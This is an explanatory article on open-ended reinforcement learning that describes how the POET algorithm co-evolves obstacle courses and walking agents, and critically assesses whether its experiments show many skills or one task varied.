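# Open-ended reinforcement learning from POET onwards: do co-evolving environments teach many skills or vary one task?

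## Environments, tasks and open-endedness: the background

In open-ended reinforcement learning, an algorithm produces the training problems as well as the agents that solve them. Machine-learning researchers more commonly pick a problem, such as recognising photographs or playing Go, and improve their algorithms until one solves it. Researchers in open-endedness want a process that keeps producing new and harder problems without a person designing each one, as biological evolution has done for more than a billion years. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm behind much of this work. POET invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot, trains a separate agent for each course, and sometimes copies an agent into another course where it does better than the agent already there.

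POET and its successors have led to a dispute about what their agents learn. A population of simulated robots that learns to cross hundreds of generated courses may have acquired many skills, or one skill adjusted to many settings. The answer depends on what counts as a new problem, and defining that requires some vocabulary.

### Agents, rewards and levels

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a player in a game, acts inside an environment, a simulated world with its own rules of motion. At each moment it receives an observation (its sensor readings), chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the correct action. The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return, the total reward over a whole attempt. As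 the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, "a reward signal defines the goal of the agent".

POET's robot, the walker, is a two-dimensional figure with a hull on two legs and a motor at each hip and knee. An action is four numbers, one for each motor. An observation is 24 numbers: ten distances from a rangefinder that scans the ground ahead, and fourteen readings from the body itself, such as the tilt of the hull, the speed of the joints and whether each leg touches the ground. At every step the walker receives

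reward = 130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

unless it falls, in which case it receives −100 and the attempt ends. The attempt also ends after 2,000 steps, or when the walker reaches the far side.

The body, physics and reward are the same in every course. Only the ground changes, and it may have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough stretches. A level is one concrete course, and an environment encoding is the set of numbers (in other systems a network or a program) from which software builds a level. Many papers call each course "an environment", but the word "level", borrowed from video games, distinguishes the course from what all the courses share.

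POET encodes each obstacle course as eight numbers and a random seed. Three pairs of numbers set the ranges for gap width, stump height and stair height, and the other two numbers set how many stairs there are and how rough the course is. If the pair for gaps is (0.4, 1.2), for example, the software draws a random width between 0.4 and 1.2 for every gap. Because the seed is stored, the same encoding always produces the same course. To make a new course from an old one, POET moves some of the numbers up or down by a fixed step, such as 0.4 for gap width or 0.2 for stump height, and picks a new seed. Each number has a maximum, such as 10 for gap width and 5 for stump height.

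Such an encoding fixes in advance which levels can exist. No choice of the eight numbers produces a moving platform, a locked door or a reason to walk backwards. Parametric variation means changing numerical settings while the body, the rules and the goal stay the same. Whether it can ever change the task, meaning what the agent must achieve, depends on how tasks are distinguished. If the reward defines the goal, every course poses the same task, because the same reward formula applies to all of them. But a low stump requires a high step and a wide gap requires a leap, so someone who distinguishes tasks by the skills they demand could reasonably count these as two tasks.

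### Local optima and stepping stones

Training by small improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although some quite different policy would do far better. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained walkers from scratch on difficult courses that POET had already produced and solved. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a serious obstacle. One of them slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of a wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. A walker that stands still keeps the reward it has earned, while one that jumps clumsily falls and loses 100 points. A good jump would score higher, but small changes lead to it only through clumsy jumps, which all score worse than standing still.

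Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such problems to a finger trap, the woven tube that grips harder the more the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push inward, which looks like the opposite of progress. They call an objective deceptive when following it leads away from the solution like this. (Stanley later became one of POET's authors.)

One remedy is a curriculum, an ordering of training levels that usually runs from easy to hard. A walker that has learned to hop over narrow gaps needs only a slightly larger hop when the gaps widen. A curriculum works only if earlier learning carries over, so the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) also covers methods for transferring knowledge between tasks. Somebody must also know the right order. Lehman and Stanley describe hand-built sequences as difficult, ad hoc and dependent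 on close knowledge of the problem, and they doubt that anyone can list the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal beforehand. Researchers call these steps stepping stones, meaning solutions to one problem that later help with another. They are hard to plan for because they need not resemble weaker versions of the final solution.

Lehman and Stanley's own proposal, novelty search, drops the goal altogether. It is an evolutionary algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidates (here neural networks), copies some of them with random changes, and repeats. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm favours the candidates that score best on the goal. Novelty search favours the candidates whose behaviour differs most from earlier behaviour. The experimenter first decides what to record about a behaviour, for instance the spot where a robot ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance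 from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Novelty search differs from random wandering because it rewards behaviours only while they are new. At first, a two-legged robot scores highly just by falling over in a new way. Once the search has used up the ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

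Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with objective-based search in a maze whose dead ends lie close to the goal. Evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, in 4 with random selection, and in 39 with novelty search. In a test with a simulated biped, walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average over 50 runs, against 2.88 metres for walkers selected for distance.

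Two further tests in the same paper show how much the result depends on the set-up. When the experimenters removed part of the outer wall, a robot could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 runs of 100, and the goal-directed search in 2. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, so that places far apart but equally close to the goal counted as the same, novelty search succeeded in 11 runs of 40. Novelty search depends on a person's judgement about which differences matter. That judgement is harder to make when an algorithm has to decide which levels are new.

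Novelty search has no mechanism for improving performance, so quality-diversity algorithms add one that works separately within each region of the behaviour space. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes the aim as dividing the space of possible behaviours into niches and finding the best performer in each. MAP-Elites does this with a grid that keeps the best performer found for each cell. Novelty search with local competition, an earlier variant, compares a candidate's performance only with that of others that behave similarly. In its first demonstration, a single run produced a collection of virtual creatures with different bodies and ways of walking.

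Maintaining many niches also lets the algorithm test a newcomer from one niche in all the others and install it wherever it beats the champion. Researchers call this goal-switching, and POET uses the same idea when it copies agents between courses. Wang and colleagues point to the Innovation Engine, a program that evolved pictures until an image classifier confidently assigned them to particular kinds of object. The ancestors of a successful picture had often been champions in seemingly unrelated categories.

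*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) found something similar in self-copying computer programs. Populations that evolved in isolation on one complex task consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Programs that solved complex polynomial tasks appeared reliably only when the researchers divided the population among different tasks and allowed a little migration between the groups. This arrangement is close to the one POET uses, but the study provides little direct evidence about walking robots.

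### Mazes and solvers that evolve together

In all these experiments the problem is fixed, so a search that explores a maze can discover no more than the maze allows. Self-play only partly removes this limit, because the opponent improves but the game stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task will lead to an intelligence that also writes poetry and invents mathematics. They write that this would require environments to change as well, ultimately including the reward function.

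Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, built a direct predecessor of POET in which the problems do change. A minimal criterion is a pass mark for reproduction. Any individual that reaches it may have offspring, and nobody ranks those that pass against one another. Brant and Stanley kept two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer a robot through mazes, and gave each a criterion that refers to the other:

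- A solver may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the maze population.
- A maze may reproduce if at least one solver in the solver population solves it.

The offspring differ slightly from their parents. New mazes that no solver can complete do not reproduce, and neither do new solvers that cannot complete any maze. A maze with an extra turn survives if some solver can complete it, and later solvers can then qualify to reproduce by completing it too. The method needs no definition of novel behaviour and no archive of past behaviour. In a single run, the mazes became more complex and varied widely in layout, and solvers evolved that could complete them. This is good evidence that two populations can drive each other's evolution without an explicit objective. It is weaker evidence of varied skill, because every solver has the same task of getting through a maze.

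Minimal criterion coevolution does not optimise networks within each maze. A network qualifies even if it barely solves a maze, and nothing pushes it or its descendants to solve that maze faster or more reliably, so the run never shows how well the maze could be solved. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maze slightly harder than one the population already solves, which a network could learn to solve with a little training. Complexity therefore grows only by drift, when a random change makes a maze harder and an existing network happens to solve it anyway. POET addresses both problems by training each agent on its own course and keeping courses that look learnable.

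### What "open-ended" means

The term "open-endedness" reached machine learning largely from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution and other living processes in software. Researchers there wanted to know why simulated evolution runs out of new forms when natural evolution, so far, has not. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the phrase "open-ended learning" in 2022 and found very few that tried to define it. Some authors apply it to a world that keeps supplying problems, others to an agent that keeps setting itself goals. Sigaud and colleagues propose a deliberately minimal definition, in which a process is open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something new to that observer.

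An older approach lists what a world needs before open-ended evolution can occur in it. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made it possible for giraffes to evolve.
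3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The potential size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle, so that the way the software represents them never becomes the ceiling.

They tested the list in Chromaria, an artificial world of coloured creatures, where evolution stagnated when they removed one of the conditions. They present all four conditions as hypotheses and leave open whether the four together would be enough. This caution is reasonable. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses a simple evolving program whose creator claimed that it already met every requirement in the literature and concluded that researchers should work on defining complexity and diversity instead.

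*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a testable definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as levels, policies or scientific papers. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, number T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

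Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. For example, a student who reads another laboratory's papers in order may find each line of work increasingly surprising, yet understand the latest paper better for having read the earlier ones.

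A television that shows random noise fails the test for lack of novelty. The picture never repeats, but the observer soon learns the overall pattern of the noise, and after that no future frame is harder to predict, on average, than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each channel may be a surprise, so novelty holds, but learnability fails because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Learnability requires the prediction error to fall with every additional artifact the observer sees. Hughes and colleagues suggest a softer version for practical use, in which the probability that the error doesn't fall must stay below some small δ.

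The definition uses the observer's measure of error to capture what is interesting, with no separate term for it. This measure determines which features of an artifact count. The observer also has limited time to watch, so a system can be open-ended up to some horizon but not beyond it.

Both points apply to generated levels, as a simple artificial case shows. Suppose a generator widens a single gap by the same amount each time, forever. One observer always guesses that future gaps will match the last one seen. The error is larger for courses further ahead, but for any given future course it shrinks as the observer sees more, so both inequalities hold and the generator is open-ended for this observer. Another observer notices the constant increment and can predict every later course exactly after seeing two, so nothing after that is novel. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority,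 which helps, though people also differ in what they notice. Lehman and Stanley had already met this difficulty in their maze, where novelty search could keep producing networks that stop at slightly different points. They expected a human observer to find the result underwhelming.

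## POET: how the algorithm works

POET makes new courses almost as simply as the gap-widening generator does, by slightly changing a few numbers in the description of an old one. Most of the algorithm deals with which new courses to keep and which agent should train on each. POET maintains a list of pairs, each with one course and one agent. The list starts with one pair, a flat course and a neural network with random weights. In the main 2019 experiments, it could grow to 20 pairs.

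### The walker and its score

Wang and colleagues adapted their walker from Gym, OpenAI's library of test environments. Going by the list in Gym's *BipedalWalker v2*, the fourteen body readings among its 24 inputs are the hull's angle and rate of turning, the walker's horizontal and vertical speed, the angle and speed of each of the four joints, and a contact signal for each leg. They don't include coordinates, so the policy has no direct reading of how far the walker has come or which course it is on, and has to respond to the ground as the rangefinder detects it.

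The policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units each and about 2,800 weights. It has no memory of earlier time steps.

A walker's score is its return for one attempt. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, which documents the current version of the original walker, covering a whole course earns at least 300 points for forward movement, and a walker needs a score of 300 to solve it. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which in their experience guarantees a reasonably efficient walk. A walker that finishes the course can still score below 230 if it wastes too much effort on the way.

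### The numbers that describe a course

The eight numbers behind each course have the following starting values, steps and limits:

| Obstacle parameter | Value at first mutation | Size of later mutations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (lowest, highest) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Gap width (lowest, highest) | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| Stair height (lowest, highest) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
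| Number of stairs | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

The first time POET picks an obstacle type for mutation, it adds that type to the course with its starting values. Later mutations change those values by fixed steps. Roughness has no fixed step because Wang and colleagues found that even very small differences in it could affect the walker considerably. Their main experiments left out stairs, leaving only five numbers: roughness and the lower and upper ends of the ranges for gaps and stumps.

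### How POET adds courses

In each iteration of POET's main loop, every agent takes one training step on its own course. At longer intervals, POET tests whether any agent should take over another's course and tries to add new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up built on the same loop, tested transfers every 25 iterations and tried to add courses every 150. The 2019 runs must have used a different interval for new courses, since one of them produced a course at iteration 400.

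An attempt to add courses runs as follows:

1. POET collects the pairs whose agent scores at least 200 on its own course. Such an agent can generally reach the far end, though it may still fall short of 230.
2. It picks a parent at random from these pairs and makes a mutated copy of its course, and repeats this until it has 512 child courses. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. It runs the copied agent on the child course and throws the child away unless the score lies between 50 and 300.
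4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty.
5. Working down the ranking, it lets every agent in the population try the child course, and the best one takes the place of the copied agent. The child must then pass the 50-to-300 test again, because the newcomer may find the course too easy.
6. Children that pass join the population until POET has admitted its quota for the round. If there are now more than 20 pairs, the oldest leave.

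The filter in step 3 is POET's minimal criterion. Its floor of 50 is lower than it may look. A walker that falls loses 100 points, so it must first collect 150 to reach the floor, which takes it roughly halfway through the course. A walker that gets stuck at an obstacle without falling needs to cover only about a sixth of the course. POET therefore keeps many courses that no agent can cross yet, which minimal criterion coevolution would have deleted. The filter is also somewhat crude, because the score depends on where the obstacles happen to lie. A child environment may pass with a seed that puts the widest gap near the far end but fail with another seed.

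In step 4, POET measures a child's novelty as novelty search does, by the average distance to its nearest neighbours, but it compares encodings instead of behaviours. It averages the straight-line distances from the child's list of numbers to the five nearest lists among all current and past courses. POET keeps past courses in an archive so that repeating one doesn't count as novel.

These distances are calculated from the raw numbers, so they depend on the units. A mutation that raises both ends of the gap range by one step moves the encoding by √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, while the same change to the stump range moves it by about 0.28. A one-step change to gaps therefore counts twice as much as one to stumps, regardless of what either requires of the walker. The ranking can also treat two courses as very different even when the same gait solves both. In 2020, Wang and colleagues replaced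 this measure with one that compares how agents perform.

The 2019 paper gives conflicting accounts of which children are admitted when too many pass the filter. The main text says the ones with the lowest scores, meaning the hardest, are admitted. The pseudocode ranks them by novelty, as does *POET*, the post on Uber's website that accompanied the paper (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019). The 2020 paper also describes the original algorithm as admitting the most novel children, so that is probably what the software did.

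POET retires courses by age alone, removing the oldest course and its agent whether or not the agent has solved it. What the agent learned survives only if a copy of the agent has already moved to another course.

### Training by evolution strategies

POET trains its agents with evolution strategies, an old family of optimisation methods. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that one version could train neural networks on games and simulated robots, and POET uses that version. OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), describes the method as "guess and check".

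Write θ for the full list of the policy's weights. In one training step the algorithm makes n copies of the policy and adds random noise to the weights of each. Copy number i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and σ sets how strong the noise is. Each copy makes one attempt at the course and brings back its score, Fᵢ. The weights then change to

θ(new) = θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × [F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ]

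The sum weights each piece of noise by the score it produced, so θ moves towards the changes that scored well. The learning rate α scales how far it moves.

Suppose a policy has a single weight of 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Adding noise of +1 and −1 to two copies gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and they score 220 and 200. The sum in brackets is 220 − 200 = 20, so the change is 0.01 × 20 / (2 × 0.1) = 1. The weight jumps to 1.5, far outside the range that the copies explored. Salimans and colleagues, and later POET, avoid such jumps by first replacing the scores with ranks, which also stops one outlier from dominating the update. If the better copy counts as +0.5 and the worse as −0.5, the sum is 1 and the weight moves to 0.55.

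The method uses only the final score of each attempt, so it doesn't have to work out how a small change in a knee's torque would have altered a landing two seconds later. It also copes with falls, where a tiny change in the weights can lower the score by 100 points at once. The algorithm maximises the average score of the noisy copies, which smooths these sudden drops into gradual ones. But if none of the copies clears a wide gap, their scores contain no evidence that jumping would help.

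In POET, n is 512. The noise σ starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a thousandth at every step until it reaches 0.01, which takes about 2,300 steps. The learning rate falls more slowly, from 0.01 to 0.001. Both return to their starting values whenever an agent transfers in from another course, so the new agent begins by exploring widely. POET also applies Adam, a standard rule that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, to each update, so its actual steps differ from the simple arithmetic here.

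With 20 agents and 512 copies of each, one iteration of POET requires 10,240 attempts of up to 2,000 time steps each. A run of 25,200 iterations took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

Evolution strategies, which POET uses to train its agents, can produce varied gaits from a single task. When Salimans and colleagues used them to train a three-dimensional humanoid on one fixed walking task, they obtained a wide range of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, which they never saw with the more conventional method they used for comparison. OpenAI attributed the variety to training settling in different local optima. Different gaits among POET's agents are therefore weak evidence that the agents faced different tasks.

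### Moving agents between courses

When POET tests transfers, it takes each course in turn and gives every other agent in the population two chances to take it over. In a direct transfer, the agent attempts the course without further training. In a proposal transfer, it first takes one step of evolution strategies on that course, which can be enough for an agent that has the right skill but needs a small adjustment to the new terrain. If the best of all these candidates scores higher than the course's current agent, a copy of it replaces that agent.

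Proposals account for nearly all of the computation in the search for transfers. Each proposal takes 512 attempts, and 20 courses with 19 visitors each require 380 proposals, or 194,560 attempts per round. If POET runs a round every 25 iterations, ordinary training between rounds takes 256,000 attempts, so searching for transfers adds about three quarters to the computation. In 2020, Wang and colleagues considered the rule computationally demanding and too lenient, because scores vary by chance and a lucky visitor could replace a resident. They later tightened the rule.

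The transfer rule does not depend on how similar two courses are or which descended from which. Learning in an ordinary curriculum passes in one direction only, but in POET it can also pass from a child course back to its parent, or between courses on separate branches of the family tree. This is how the algorithm looks for stepping stones without anyone having to predict them.

When POET transfers an agent to another course, the incoming network replaces the current one entirely, so any ability that only the current agent had is lost from that course. POET also doesn't reward agents for doing well on courses other than their own. Its design therefore favours specialists, and a generalist would emerge only by accident or because a single course happened to contain many kinds of obstacle.

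### From flat ground to a very hard course

Wang and colleagues call a course "extremely challenging" if its highest stumps reach at least 2.4, its widest gaps at least 6.0 and its roughness at least 4.5. The hard version of the original Gym walker goes up to 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0 on the same measures. Every run begins on flat ground, and the number of mutations between that and an extremely challenging course measures how far apart they are.

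- **Stumps.** The first mutation sets the top of the range to 0.4. The remaining 2.0 takes ten steps of 0.2, which makes 11 mutations.
- **Gaps.** The first mutation sets the top to 0.8. The remaining 5.2 takes 13 steps of 0.4, which makes 14.
- **Roughness.** Each mutation adds at most 0.6, so 4.5 takes at least 8. An average draw is 0.3, and at that rate it takes about 15.

A single child can mutate several numbers at once, so these counts can overlap. The shortest possible line of descent has 14 generations, with everything moving upwards together:

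| Generation | Highest stump | Widest gap | Roughness, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat ground) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 2.4 | 4.8 | target passed |
| 14 | target reached | 6.0 | target passed |

If only one kind of obstacle changes at a time, the line needs at least 11 + 14 + 8 = 33 generations. Courses had a chance to reproduce every 150 iterations in the 2020 experiments, so the short route would take at least 2,100 iterations and the long one at least 4,950. Both fit easily into a run of 25,200. Real lines of descent are longer than either, because mutations can also lower a number and a course cannot have children until its agent scores 200.

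The score filter rejects a child course if the walker's score on it is too low or too high. In an early example reported by Wang, Stanley and Clune, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up, and scored 298 at iteration 400. POET made a child course with some small stumps. The same walker often stumbled there and scored 207, well within the allowed range, so the child could join the population.

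By iteration 1,175 the flat course had a better walker, with a score of 311. If POET then made a child of the flat course whose only change was a roughness of 0.02, the walker would still score about 311, and POET would reject the child as too easy because the score is above the ceiling of 300. A child with stumps of 0.4 might bring the same walker's score below 300. As a course's walker improves, POET has to make larger changes to the course to produce a child it will accept.

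The floor matters more in later generations. For example, a course at the eighth generation of the short route has gaps of up to 3.6 and roughness of 4.8, and its child might widen the gaps to 4.0 and raise the stumps. If the inherited walker falls into the first wide gap, a quarter of the way through the course, it earns perhaps 75 points and loses 100, for a score of about −25. POET then rejects the child, even if the walker would have learned to jump a little further in a few hundred training steps. A sibling that only raises the stumps may pass.

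The filter and the novelty ranking work against each other. Children that change several numbers at once tend to be further from existing courses, so they rank higher, but they are also more likely to score below 50 and be filtered out. Because each batch has 512 children, POET can lose most of these larger changes and still continue the lineage if one child survives and its agent then trains back up to 200, with or without help from a transfer.

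### What the encoding can change

The numbers in the encoding have maximum values, and Wang and colleagues expected the system to reach the limits of its difficulty eventually. Stump heights are set as a range whose ends move in steps of 0.2 up to 5.0. Each end has at most 26 possible values, which gives at most 351 ranges. Gaps also have at most 351 ranges, so there are at most 123,201 settings for stumps and gaps together, not counting stairs. Roughness and the random seed add endless variety, but only in the exact shape and arrangement of the same obstacles.

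The walker's body also sets a limit, since no policy can make it jump further than its legs allow. Wang and colleagues suggested that later versions might evolve the body along with the terrain. In the version they built, the encoding can change only the stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, and the random seed that determines their details. The walker's body and sensors, the physics, the reward formula, the left-to-right direction of travel and the time limit are the same in every course.

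## POET: what the experiments found

Within that encoding, Wang and colleagues set out to show that POET can master courses that its own training method, evolution strategies (ES), can't master in simpler ways. They compared it with ES trained from scratch on the finished course, ES trained on a curriculum leading directly to that course, and POET without transfers. The full POET beat all three on the hardest courses. The strength of this evidence depends on how the team chose the courses and on what else differed between POET and the alternatives.

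### Training from scratch

In the first set of tests, each POET run could use only one kind of obstacle, either gaps, rough ground or stumps. Wang and colleagues took a hard course from each run, and added a descent over oversized stairs and a rough course that mixed gaps with stumps. They then used ES to train five new walkers on each of the five courses, each starting from different random weights. Each walker trained for up to 16,000 steps, twice as many as the researcher David Ha had given walkers of the same kind.

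| Course | Best score in five runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hillsides | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Oversized stairs, going down | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

A walker needs 230 points to solve a course, and POET's walkers scored above that on all five. The walkers trained from scratch stopped moving before the first serious obstacle. Moving forward through a whole course earns about 300 points, so the best of their 25 runs covered roughly an eighth of the course.

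ES is a reasonable method for this robot, since it had already done well on the hard version of Gym's walker, which has the same kinds of obstacle at lower difficulty.

Each course that POET creates is unique, so Wang and colleagues had only one POET score to compare with five control scores. They used a single-sample t-test, which checks whether the average of a few numbers differs from one fixed value, and assumed that POET's scores would centre on the one they had. The test gave p < 0.01 for every course. The controls' failure is clear without a test when the scores are 39.6 against 230. But the test can't estimate how often POET would solve such a course, because a course entered the comparison only after POET had solved it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose courses after the fact and argue that an algorithm with no set target makes some of this necessary. That's fair, but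 the comparison is still one-sided, because they didn't take hard courses from elsewhere and check whether POET would ever reach them.

The noise schedule may also have encouraged the freezing. The noise in ES reaches its minimum after about 2,300 steps, so for about six sevenths of a 16,000-step run, ES tries only very small changes, which are unlikely to turn a frozen walker into a jumping one. Each transfer in POET resets the noise, but Wang and colleagues don't report a run from scratch with similar restarts.

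### A curriculum that heads straight for the target

Wang and colleagues also compared POET with a stronger baseline that starts on easy courses. For this comparison they let POET combine gaps, stumps and roughness, and sorted the courses it solved by how many of three thresholds each met: 2.4 for stumps, 6.0 for gaps and 4.5 for roughness. A challenging course meets one threshold, a very challenging course meets two, and an extremely challenging course meets all three.

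The classes are crude. A course with stumps up to 2.2, gaps up to 5.6 and roughness of 4.4 belongs to none of them, although it exceeds Gym's hard version on every count. The conditions also concern only the top of each range, so whether a course contains a gap near the maximum width depends on the random seed. Still, the classes track difficulty. Among the courses it solved, POET took an average of 638 iterations after creating a challenging course to solve it, 1,180 for a very challenging one and 2,178 for an extremely challenging one.

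From each of the three main runs, Wang and colleagues drew two solved courses per class at random, which gave 18 targets. They then tried to reach each target five times with what they call a direct-path curriculum:

1. A walker with random weights starts on flat ground and trains with ES.
2. When it scores 200, the mark at which POET lets a course have children, it moves to a new course.
3. The software makes the new course from the old one. Each obstacle setting has an even chance of staying the same or rising by its usual step, until it reaches the target's value.
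4. This continues until the walker solves the target or the budget runs out.

A target with gaps up to 6.0 needs 15 increases of 0.4, so reaching it takes about 30 courses on average. The budget was the number of ES steps POET used on the target and its direct ancestors, including the line of descent through any transfers.

To measure how close a control run came, Wang and colleagues compared the target with the nearest course that the run had solved. They divided the difference in each of the five settings by a maximum (8 for roughness and for both ends of the gap range, 3 for both ends of the stump range) and combined the results:

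distance = (1/√5) × √(sum of the five squared differences)

The distance between flat ground and a course with every setting at its maximum is 1. If a run matched its target except that its widest gap was 3.2 instead of 6.0, the distance between them would be 0.35/√5, or about 0.16.

The direct path often solved the challenging targets but fell short of the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. The distance between where it stopped and the target grew significantly from each class to the next (p < 0.01). That growth is not very informative, because harder targets lie further from flat ground, and a curriculum that always stalls at about the same point will end up further from them. It does confirm that the direct path has a limit and that POET got past it.

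The reason POET got above it is less clear. Wang and colleagues credit the many parallel paths and the transfers between them, but POET also filters out new courses that are too hard for the walker. The direct path has only one next course, drawn at random, and two or three of its settings have usually risen at once. A walker that can't learn it stays there until the budget runs out. A direct path that could reject courses that were too hard would have been a better test of the parallel paths.

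The budget is also debatable, because it leaves out the computation POET spends on testing transfers and all the training on courses outside the target's ancestry. Leaving out the other courses is reasonable if the aim is a large collection of solved courses, since that training produces other entries in the collection. But someone who wants one particular course solved needs the whole run, about 61,000 core-hours (256 processor cores for ten days), and Wang and colleagues concede that POET can't guarantee reaching a chosen target. In 2020 they repeated both controls on richer terrain, using ES and a second learning algorithm and counting transfers in the budget. POET again clearly outperformed the controls on the later, harder courses.

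The team's public claims were stronger than its data. In their post on Uber's website, Wang and colleagues presented the experiment as validating the hypothesis that "POET or something like it is necessary" to find such solutions. But the experiment rules out just one simple curriculum, which can only make courses harder and can't go back to try another route. The 2019 paper doesn't test any of the many other kinds of curriculum, including those that track how fast the learner improves and pick the next course accordingly.

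### Copying agents between courses

The 2019 runs include a vivid example of a stepping stone. At iteration 400, POET copied a crouching, shuffling walker from flat ground to a course with small stumps, where over several hundred more iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and then developed a faster gait that used less energy.

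To test whether the crouching walker would have learned to walk upright without transfers, Wang and colleagues trained it only on flat ground for 3,000 iterations. It kept crouching and scored 309, while the upright walker scored 349 after the same amount of training. Practice on a harder course can therefore produce a better gait for an easier one.

The post on Uber's website states that the upright gait "would never have been found without transfer", but the check supports this only for one walker in one run, over 3,000 iterations. A walker that started with different random weights might have stood up at once, since Salimans and colleagues had already seen ES settle on very different gaits for a single task.

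Wang and colleagues also counted how often transfers happened in the three main runs:

| Run | Replacement attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,894 | 53.62% |
| 2 | 19,014 | 49.26% |
| 3 | 18,798 | 48.89% |

A replacement attempt is one round of transfer tests on one course. When the population is full, 38 candidates compete to replace the course's current agent. The totals are consistent with a round of transfers every 25 iterations, which would give 20,160 attempts if the population were full from the start. So on average, a course got a new agent about every 50 iterations.

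A rate that high could arise even if no useful skills were transferring between courses. If all 20 agents were identical, each of the 19 visitors would still take its own slightly random training step on the course, and the best of them would often beat the resident by luck. In 2020 Wang and colleagues themselves took the rate as a sign of many false positives, and their stricter test cut it to about 22%. POET still solved the same share of extremely challenging courses, so more than half of the original replacements had apparently been unnecessary.

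Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) interpret these rates differently in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, a study of a POET-like system that plays a dungeon game. They point out that an agent able to beat all or most levels would take over all of them, and replacements would then stop. In their runs replacements continued, so they conclude that agents specialise. The argument works for their system, which tests visitors without extra training and keeps the resident in a tie. It doesn't apply to the original POET, where the extra training step can keep producing replacements by chance, even among copies of one generalist.

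The better evidence that transfer matters comes from three further runs of POET with all transfers disabled. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, whereas each of the three runs with transfers solved some. According to a figure caption in the paper, the runs without transfer never even generated such a course. If so, their lines of descent stalled before reaching that level of difficulty.

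Wang and colleagues also compared how much of the range of possible courses POET covered with and without transfers. They drew 1,000 random settings from each of the three difficulty classes and measured the distance from each setting to the nearest course that POET had created and solved. The distances were shorter with transfers (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). That p-value treats the 3,000 sampled settings as separate observations, although there were only six runs. If transfers made no difference, the three runs with transfers would still rank as the top three about one time in 20. The result is believable mainly because every run with transfers had some extremely challenging courses, while the runs without them had none.

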